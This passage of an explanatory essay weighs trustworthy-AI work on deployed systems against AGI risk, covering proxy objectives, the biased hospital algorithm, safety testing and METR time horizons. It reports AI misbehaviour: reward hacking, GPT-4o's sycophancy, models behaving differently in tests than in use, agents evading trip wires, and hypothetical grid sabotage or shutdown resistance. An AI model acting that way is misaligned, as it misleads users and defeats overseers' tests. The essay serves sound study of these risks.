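A bank that buys software to assess loans has to answer to its customers and its regulator, and it expects the people who built the software to help. Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher who wrote a textbook on trustworthy machine learning, came to the subject through similar work. His team at IBM predicted, among other things, which employees were likely to resign. He recalled on the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023) that such predictions had serious consequences for people, so the team had to be able to explain them and check that they were fair.

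Varshney starts from what makes a person trustworthy. Someone hiring a carpenter wants one who is competent, stays competent in different conditions, can explain the work and understand instructions, and serves more than their own interests. Varshney then matches each quality to properties of a machine-learning system. The lending checks in the table illustrate how a bank might measure those properties.

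| Quality in a person | Property of the system | A check on a lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accurate predictions | How often it correctly predicts repayment for borrowers whose records it has not seen |
| Reliability | Robustness to changed conditions and to attack; fairness | Accuracy in a recession; accuracy after someone plants false records in the training data; approval rates for men and women with similar finances |
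| Communication | Understandable decisions, stated uncertainty, open documentation; in the other direction, a way for people to tell the system what they value | Whether the stated reason for a rejection is the one that changed the score; whether borrowers given a 90% chance of repaying do repay 90% of the time |
| Selflessness | Use for social good; access for people with little power | How many people who could repay a loan, but whom banks used to turn away, now get one |

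A hiring system needs similar checks, with performance in the job taking the place of repayment.

Reliability is the clearest example of how a quality becomes something an engineer can work on. One threat to it is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Varshney's 2019 article in XRDS, a magazine for computing students, distinguishes several kinds, each of which needs a different repair. A lender might start to attract younger applicants, the overall default rate might rise, or people with the same income and occupation as before might become less likely to repay, perhaps because prices have risen.

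One remedy he describes is to choose the model that performs best under its worst conditions. Suppose model A predicts repayment correctly 92% of the time in ordinary years and 70% in a recession, while the figures for model B are 88% and 82%. A bank that tests only on ordinary years will choose A, but one that compares each model's lowest score will choose B, giving up four points of accuracy in ordinary years to gain twelve in a recession.

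Even for systems already in use, feedback is slower than the argument from measurement implies. In Varshney's example, the lender learns whether a prediction was right only three years after making the loan, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The last row of the table is also much harder to measure than the first, since people disagree about what counts as a social benefit. Varshney tells practitioners to spend a long time considering what a system is for, and whether anyone should build it, before choosing an algorithm.

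Practitioners can confine their work to systems already in use without dismissing AGI risk, and Varshney doesn't dismiss it in his remarks. He said the harms people meet every day, such as chatbots that bully their users, are "where our focus needs to be". But he also said it was great that people pointed out other risks, and that he encouraged it. He did not think a complete moratorium would help safety research.

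His position is easy to defend for an individual. Someone who audits a loan program has the skill to protect its applicants and has agreed to do so, and the applicants would be worse off if the auditor left to study superintelligence. Nobody blames a heart surgeon for not working on pandemics. The defence is weaker for a whole profession or a government. People whom a future system might harm are not yet anyone's clients, so no one will protect them if everyone attends only to existing clients.

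Russell wants a new law requiring developers to prove to regulators, before release, that their systems won't do certain unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. Makers of aircraft and medicines already have to show that their products are safe. The law would make preventing loss of control part of somebody's ordinary job, and a regulator would check the results.

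Varshney also uses aviation, but he thinks its history suggests that AI developers should now turn their focus to safety. Engineers spent the half-century from the Wright brothers to the Boeing 707 getting aircraft to work, and the next half-century making them safe. By his figures, deaths per mile flown are now 300 to 400 times lower than in the 1970s. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. Lenders can learn from their mistakes in the same way, although the applicants they wrongly reject are still harmed. But this method wouldn't work for a failure that left nobody alive to investigate it.

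### Rights, and the arithmetic of extinction

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, confines its work to systems already in use for reasons of rights and democracy. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and rejects only the idea that AGI should be the sole focus. They also object to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about such risks. Effective altruists try to do the most good by weighing evidence, often with calculations.

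Some practitioners object to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a set path whatever people decide. If policymakers assume AGI is inevitable, they discuss how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds this determinism in an essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI, in which humanity learns to "melt sand", turns it into computer chips and ends up with AI. The essay leaves out the investors and companies who chose to build AI.

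The objection applies better to Altman than to many people who fear extinction. Loi and colleagues name Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as a pessimistic determinist, and cite an article in which he demanded that everyone shut AI development down. He would have little reason to demand that if he thought nobody could stop it. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic partly because colleagues reasoned that a competitor would go ahead anyway, was attacking the same fatalism that AlgorithmWatch attacks.

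These practitioners also object to false precision. A probability of human-level AI by 2030 comes from asking experts what they think, rather than from counting many trials, as with coin tosses. Putting such opinions into a formula makes them look more certain than they are.

Ng's Senate statement shows that people on the other side can do this too. He estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction within a century by multiplying three probabilities:

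- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- The other leading systems fail to notice it or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- It gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million, which Ng translated into one extinction every billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and he wanted government agencies to do a proper one. The second step looks the weakest, because it requires the chance that the other systems fail when one has already gone rogue. If that one went rogue because of a training method that all the companies use, the others may have the same fault. Someone who puts each step at 1 in 10 gets 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times Ng's result. Neither set of numbers is based on observed frequencies.

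Still, nobody can avoid judging how large a risk is. A government that spends nothing on a risk is treating it as small, even if no official has estimated it. Loi and colleagues are right to distrust precise estimates, but their warning applies equally to confidence that the risk is negligible.

Their most philosophical objection is that putting extinction first only seems politically neutral, which they call the illusion of neutrality. It seems neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the calculation behind it includes the number of lives and leaves out dignity and justice. On a rights-based view, a government may not violate someone's rights today merely because doing so would slightly lower a future risk. This is a serious objection to basing every decision on that calculation, but it isn't a reason to ignore extinction, since killing everyone would also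 violate everyone's rights.

According to Loi and colleagues, extinction comes out on top because longtermists multiply even a 1% chance by "virtually infinite future generations". Some longtermists do argue this way. But the conclusion doesn't need future generations at all, as a calculation with only the people now alive shows:

*expected deaths = probability of extinction × number of people alive*

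A 1% chance that 8 billion people die means 80 million expected deaths, about the population of Germany. The table repeats the calculation for two other probabilities. Its last column adds a trillion future people, an arbitrary number, to show when counting them makes a difference.

| Chance of extinction | Source of the figure | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected lives lost if a trillion future people count too |
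|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade | 800 million | About 100 billion |
| 1% | The illustration used by Loi and colleagues | 80 million | About 10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Ng's illustration, for the next century | 800 | About 100,000 |

If the probability of extinction is 1% or more, someone who cares only about people now alive has a strong reason to worry. At Ng's figure, the expected toll is 800 deaths over a century, far fewer than many ordinary dangers cause, and only a person who counts future generations could still give the risk high priority. The criticism of longtermism is therefore a sound objection to people who think the probability is tiny but still want to put extinction first. It has much less force against Hubinger, whose estimate is high enough to justify concern without counting future generations.

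The calculation doesn't show that the probability is 1% or that anyone can reduce it. The right figure depends on evidence about AI systems and on how a catastrophe would happen, and experts' guesses differ widely. A research programme that lowered the probability from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 expected lives, which would justify a large budget. A programme that had no effect would waste money that might have gone to a hospital, however large the danger. A badly chosen programme could even raise the risk. Marcus thinks this has happened, because the alarm has enriched the companies building AI and, by his account, no safety work that its supporters paid for has led to a demonstrated solution.

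Forlini (2026) made a similar complaint about Coxon's warning in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, writing that the warning left the public anxious and didn't say what anyone was supposed to do. Practitioners who work on deployed systems can usually say what they would do next. The table doesn't offset that advantage, though a large enough danger is also a reason to look for something that would help.

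In a possible answer from AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues describe a route to disaster in which rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but admit the argument needs more empirical research. If they are right, protecting rights today would also lower the risk of extinction. But they would need to estimate by how much, using the kind of uncertain probabilities they criticise.

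### Objections to AGI as a goal

Some researchers leave AGI out because they think it is a bad thing for a science to aim at. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the idea makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. One of the sixteen authors, Margaret Mitchell, also co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper. They describe six traps:

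- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing, which is how Jensen Huang could announce AGI without defining it.
- **Bad science.** Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute. One research team took a model's ability to connect an object with its surroundings as evidence of "imagination".
- **Presumed neutrality.** Researchers present intelligence as a purely technical measure, although deciding which abilities count as intelligent involves a judgement about which ones are valuable.
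- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money selects a goal that has not earned its place. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", so an ability that nobody pays for does not count.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work becomes harder. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", from handling many tasks to handling many kinds of data.
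- **Normalised exclusion.** The field gets used to leaving people out when it sets its goals, so the paper recommends bringing in more disciplines and communities.

For a practitioner, the most useful recommendation is to be specific. An engineer can measure whether a program finds tumours equally well in women and men, but "make AGI safe" doesn't specify what to measure. Emily Bender extends the complaint to the term "AI" itself, which she says "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies" (UW Tech Policy Lab, *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, 2026).

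Disagreement over a definition isn't enough to disqualify a subject, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say that it is. They point out that people also dispute what privacy and fairness mean, and that mathematical definitions of fairness can conflict. Researchers deal with this by stating which definition they are using. AGI researchers could do the same, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit some of them with doing so.

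The more important reply is that pursuing a bad goal can still be dangerous. AI companies are trying to build AGI whether or not the concept is sound, so people need to know what could go wrong. Those who worry about the results can follow the paper's advice to drop the word and ask whether a model resists shutdown, breaks into other systems or helps a beginner make a pathogen, which are questions as specific as the one about tumours. The paper is therefore a strong argument against organising research around AGI, but not for leaving out the dangers people discuss under that name.

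### Who gains from the fear, and who gains from ignoring it

Other practitioners stay away from AGI because they distrust the people and ideas behind it. In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the AI safety movement to seven overlapping ideologies, which they named TESCREAL, from the ideologies' initials. *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists them as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of several of these look forward to technology that remakes the human species. Gebru and Torres connect the ideologies to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and say the ideologies inherited its ideas about IQ.

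Gebru and Torres also see a religious pattern in these ideologies, with a choice between utopia and apocalypse. On this reading, the threat of apocalypse makes believers want to build AGI first. *Whose Safety?* adds that the humanity these believers promise to save does not really include Black and marginalised people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about existential risk can be used to justify leaving control of AGI to a few people.

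This explains why people who say AI might kill everyone went on to found companies that build it, which otherwise seems very odd. But an idea can have disreputable supporters and still be true. Russell's Senate statement quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, before most of the seven movements existed. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) separates a concept, such as justice, from the conceptions people have of it. By this distinction, TESCREAL describes one conception of AI safety, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in history. A person can reject that view and still want AI to be safe.

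The origins of an idea matter more when its supporters ask others to trust their judgement. If a 10% risk of extinction is an expert's opinion, it is reasonable to ask what else that expert believes and who pays them, whereas a reader can check a proof without knowing the mathematician's politics. The answers might lower a reader's confidence in the 10% figure, but the reader can't use them to work out a better one.

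The simpler suspicion is that fear of AI serves financial interests. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies spread fear to get licensing rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them, since small competitors can't afford the paperwork. He added that nonprofits raise funds on the fear and individuals earn speaking fees from it, though he accepted that some worried people are sincere. Loi and colleagues think extinction talk suits companies because it costs them nothing, since their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. It also lets companies present themselves as responsible and avoid questions about the harm they do now.

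These two accounts are hard to reconcile. Ng argues that the fear produces too much regulation, while AlgorithmWatch argues that it helps companies escape accountability. Both could be right about different companies or laws, but a critic then has to say which law, and whom it would help. Critics have good reason to be suspicious of a licence that only a very large company can afford, but not of a halt to training.

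Ng repeated the accusation in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. He called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was again stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported that her outlet had found people posting such warnings were imitating one another, but had found no coordination. Coxon had written that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers expressed it more strongly in private than to the press. People who wanted to profit from fear would presumably express it more strongly in public. Coxon's account is one former employee's testimony, though Hubinger backed it.

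Companies can also profit from dismissing the fear. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, told Washington not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy because an overreaction could slow AI adoption. Seven weeks later, he said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). If a financial interest discredits Anthropic's warnings, it discredits Huang's reassurances too.

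A narrow definition of trustworthy AI can be just as convenient for a company, which can publish a careful fairness report on its hiring software while training a far more capable model that it leaves out of the report. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the European guidelines on trustworthy AI, complained of "ethics washing". Trustworthy AI is also a business. IBM gives away its fairness software, and its consultants use an extended version with paying clients.

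Varshney acknowledges the commercial motive and thinks it can do good. His example in XRDS is Henry Heinz, who sold horseradish in clear glass in the 1870s, when other food companies were adding wood fibre to their products and some were hiding the contents in dark containers. Heinz opened his factory to visitors, and his company lobbied for the law that made American food manufacturers meet common standards. The company gained an advantage over its rivals, and the public got cleaner food. The same could be true of an AI company that asks for strict safety rules, or of one that wants regulators to concentrate on biased loan software.

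People could settle some of the disagreements behind the accusations without knowing anyone's motives. Ng thinks releasing AI models openly makes them safer because outsiders find and repair faults, while Russell thinks it makes them much more dangerous because anyone can remove the safeguards. Researchers can measure how quickly people remove the safeguards from a released model and how quickly others repair its faults.

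## Do the same technical problems run through both?

Society would lose much less by confining work to deployed systems if the methods that make those systems trustworthy also worked on far more capable AI. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, thought that some research serves both purposes. Her examples were interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. She wanted more people to study these problems in current systems while keeping more advanced ones in mind.

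The overlap goes well beyond her two examples. But learning from failures, as aviation did, stops working when a failure is very rare, can't be undone or never shows up in tests.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that researchers "need not invoke these extreme scenarios", which they thought tended to produce imprecise speculation. They proposed five problems that engineers could already run experiments on, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

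| Problem | What the robot might do | A similar problem in a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | A video app holds viewers' attention and leaves teenagers short of sleep |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | A chatbot flatters people because they rate flattery highly |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because nobody has time to check every item | Developers can't see patient records, so they check a cancer adviser against textbooks |
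| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | A self-driving car learns on public roads |
| Distribution shift | Use its office routine on a factory floor | A lender trains a program in good years and uses it in a recession |

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer wrote down the wrong goal. Scalable oversight is needed when the designer can recognise a good result but can't practically check for one often enough. Unsafe exploration and distribution shift can occur even when the goal is right. In the first, the system does damage while it learns, and in the second, it learns too little about the conditions it will meet.

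The same problems are also related to philosophers' concerns about AGI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* links side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that harms everyone by making paperclips, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues expected all five problems to become more serious as systems acted more autonomously in more complex settings. For example, a program that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, but one that runs an industrial process may cause damage before anyone can step in.

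They strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. The two classes overlap, since one of the best-documented cases of racial bias in software was also a case of a badly chosen goal.

### When the measure replaces the goal

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers train a system to optimise in place of what they want. Let *x* be anything the system could do, *G(x)* the true value of the result and *M(x)* its score on the measure. The makers want option *b*, which has the highest *G*. Training pushes the system towards option *m*, which has the highest *M*. The cost of using the proxy is the true value lost:

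*loss = G(b) − G(m)*

The loss is never negative, and it is zero if the same option ranks first on both. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that the robot cleans better on days when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The numbers below are invented.

| What the robot does | *M*: litres of bleach used | *G*: cleanliness of the office, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
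| Wipes the desks | 1 | 4 |
| Cleans the whole office | 3 | 9 |
| Pours bleach down the drain | 20 | 0 |

A robot that knows only how to wipe desks or clean the office will clean the office, and the loss is zero. Under the same reward, a cleverer robot discovers that it can pour bleach down the drain, and the loss is 9. The amount of bleach used was a good guide to cleanliness among the options the designer had thought of. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

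The score also diverges from the true value when there is no such loophole. The score is *M(x) = G(x) + E(x)*, where *G* is the true value and *E* is the error in the measure. A system that picks the highest *M* from many options will tend to pick one with a high *G* and a large positive *E*. If *G* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the chosen option's lead over a typical option is error. A longer search finds higher scores, so the gap grows. In this mild case *G* still rises, half as fast as *M*, whereas with the drain it collapses.

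In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this kind of error in a program that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score, automatically selected those above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

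Here *G* is how much care a patient needs, and *M* is how much the patient will cost in the coming year. Cost was a reasonable choice, since insurers record it and sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons, including poverty, difficulty reaching a clinic, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. The error *E* was therefore lower for Black patients, and a program that predicted cost accurately would understate their needs. The program understated them even though race was not among its inputs.

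An auditor who checked the program against costs would have passed it. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs were similar, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers found the bias when they compared health instead. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

To see how much this mattered, they simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are shares of the patients selected, not of all Black patients, although the article's abstract calls them "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help". The simulation used health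 records from the year the program was meant to predict, so no real program could do as well.

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each program ranked highest.

| What the program predicts | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
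|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The program that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients than the one that predicted cost, but better at finding sick ones, and the Black share of the group it selected was nearly twice as large. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a new learning method. The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses, but blood pressure readings and laboratory results showed the same pattern.

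ChatGPT had a similar failure in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Here *G* is how well a reply serves the user, and *M* is the combined score. An update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

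OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. Flattery raised the score without serving the score's purpose, which Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking. A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as an audit of the hospital program would have if it had measured cost. The company tried the model on a small group of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the reward. The users liked the model and it did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. Within three days the problem was obvious, and on 28 April the company began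 restoring the old version.

The two cases differ in how much searching was involved. The hospital program accurately predicted a measure that its designers had chosen badly. Training GPT-4o meant generating enormous numbers of replies and reinforcing those that scored well, which is a good way to find unknown weaknesses in the score. People who fear advanced AI expect this second kind of error to get worse, because a more capable system can find more options like the drain.

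### Changed conditions, opaque systems and human overseers

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 list with failures of real systems. One of these systems was IBM's Watson for cancer treatment, on which a hospital in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles. The hospital abandoned the project before any doctor was confident enough to use the system on real patients.

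Watson is also an example of distribution shift in medicine. In 2018 a new drug proved very effective against tumours with a particular genetic mutation, wherever in the body they grew. US regulators approved it on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Specialists rewrote the lung cancer guidelines because of those four. Watson's recommendations stayed the same, because four cases have almost no effect on a system that learns from large numbers, whereas a doctor can read about four patients and understand why they matter.

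Opacity also affects both kinds of system, and *Mind the Gap!* pairs the transparency that AI ethics researchers want with the interpretability that AI safety researchers study. But the obstacles differ. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the hospital program's bias because they had its inputs, predictions and objective. Outsiders rarely get these, usually because a company owns them, and a law or contract can change that. The developers of a large language model already have all its files and still can't say in any detail why it gave a particular answer. Disclosure rules will help with such a model, but someone also has to work out what the disclosed numbers mean.

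Human oversight is the usual safeguard when other measures fall short, and the hospital program had it. Doctors made the final decision about most patients and had access to information that the score left out, but this made almost no difference to the racial balance. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, a difference too small to rule out chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

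### What the crash investigators found

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software did not identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was distracted by a phone. Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a white truck in Florida because its system could not distinguish the truck from the sky.

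Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber and Tesla were in effect testing on public roads, where such errors were to be expected. The US crash investigators therefore looked mainly at the safeguards. Uber's managers could review what their drivers had been doing, but they "rarely did so", and the investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla's driver had come to rely on the car and did not take over, though they could have done so at any moment.

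The Uber and Tesla crashes resemble problems that AI safety researchers had already named, but those problems concern what a machine does, and in both crashes people failed to use controls that worked. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple simulated worlds from DeepMind, includes a test of "absent supervision", or whether a machine behaves the same when nobody is watching. The Uber car did not take advantage of its driver's inattention. Related work on "safe interruptibility" studies whether a machine will let people stop it, and the Tesla did not resist its driver. The 2017 paper described its problems as "long-term" and as complementary to those of deploying current systems.

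Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list focuses too much on the developer's control over the machine. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not have in mind, which leaves out harm that a designer knowingly accepts. Netflix, for example, exposed customers' private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to learn from real cases, to study mistakes in building and maintaining systems, and to give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

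They are right that a list of machine errors misses what companies do. Their cases are too few to show how often organisations, rather than designs, are to blame, and a design change, giving the hospital program a different target, removed most of its bias. But the Uber crash ought to worry AI safety researchers in particular, because even a mathematical proof that an AI will obey its off-switch would do no good if the person beside the switch were looking at a phone.

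### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose developers run 3,000 independent tests of a system and it passes every one. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of such a clean record is

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰*

When *p* is 0.1%, the chance of a clean record is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't rule out any rate below the bound.

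| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows at 100 uses a day | Failures it allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 a day | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every ten days | 1,000 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 27 years | 1 a day |

For a lender with 100 applications a day, 3,000 tests are decent evidence, because staff can find and correct one mistake every ten days. They give much less assurance about a popular chatbot. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in spring 2025. If each had used it just once a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would have meant 500,000 failures a week. To bring the bound down to one failure over a system's lifetime, developers would need about three clean tests for every time anyone will ever use it, and even that would not be enough if a single failure could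 kill millions of people.

These figures are also the best case, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions gives much weaker evidence than testing 3,000 different questions.

Tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI researchers suspected that old public conversations might miss current failures, or misjudge how common they are, because the way people use AI has changed so much. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes one remedy, which is to take recent real conversations, remove the users' identities and replay them with the new model before releasing it. This is a clear improvement on made-up questions. It works less well for uses that begin only after the new model is released. It also works less well for an agent whose actions change files and websites, because the replay has to imitate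 those files and websites too.

The bound also assumes that a system behaves the same in a test as in use. A loan program does, because the same figures always produce the same score. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that this assumption is less reliable for recent models.

The resulting error can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.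 Underestimating a model's safety is better than overestimating it, but a test score is still an unreliable guide to real behaviour, and a better average in real work doesn't rule out a rare and serious failure.

More testing won't necessarily solve this. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that finding out whether a model behaves differently in tests requires data on how it behaves outside them. For flattery, that data is easy to get because people have millions of conversations with chatbots every day. But nobody can safely find out whether an AI would sabotage a power grid by giving it control of one. Developers have to test it on a simulated grid, and they would get their first data from outside the tests when a real grid failed.

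Amodei and colleagues noticed a version of this difficulty in 2016. They suggested planting weaknesses in a system's environment as trip wires, to reveal any agent that exploited them. They also warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

### Which methods carry over

The table sorts the methods by whether they would still help with a far more capable system.

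| Problem | Methods that carry over | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy objectives | Auditing a system with a measure that played no part in its training | Measures for work that people can't judge for themselves |
| Distribution shift | Testing under the worst conditions anyone can list; replaying recent use | Conditions nobody has seen, including a system's first real chance to do great damage |
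| Opacity | Giving auditors the inputs, outputs and objective | Working out what a large model has learned to aim for |
| Human oversight | Overseers with the time and authority to step in, and checks on whether they do | Supervising systems that know more or act faster than their overseers |
| Testing | Statistical bounds, gradual release, a quick return to the old version | Evidence about failures too rare or too severe to wait for |

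Most of the methods that carry over depend on failures that people can notice and survive. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a faulty advertising system, which its owner can replace after losing some revenue. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days, and the maker of the hospital program could change what it predicted, though patients had already missed out on care.

So the technical boundary doesn't separate present systems from future ones. A current AI agent that controls a chemical plant already needs the work in the right-hand column, while a much more capable system that only suggests recipes could mostly rely on the work in the middle column. Someone who audits loan programs helps develop methods that advanced AI will need, whether or not they ever think about AGI. But research on systems that outperform their overseers will need its own people and money.

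## Can AGI still be set aside as a distant matter?

In his comparison with Mars, Andrew Ng treated AGI as too far off to worry about, as did 42% of the respondents in Field's survey. The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to be confident that AGI is that far off, although it doesn't show that AGI is close.

### From one hour to 27

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 27-hour horizon may take only one hour to finish a task that would take a person 27 hours.

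In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

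*P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *P* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for it, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. The table uses a horizon of 27 hours and an invented *β* of 1.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% |
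| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 99% |

With these numbers, a model that can sometimes do three days' work is nearly always right only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Occasional success on longer tasks may be good enough for a programmer who can test the result and try again, but not for a hospital.

The horizons are rough. METR needed harder tasks because models had almost exhausted the old ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. An error of that size would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. However, the doubling time changed by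 less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A tenfold increase in task length also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise in time horizons since March 2025 has all been above 30 minutes, so it probably reflects real gains.

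If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, after about six more doublings, in the autumn of 2028. If today's figure were off by a factor of 2.3, that date would shift by only about four months. It matters far more whether the trend holds and whether it describes the work people actually do.

### Work without an answer key
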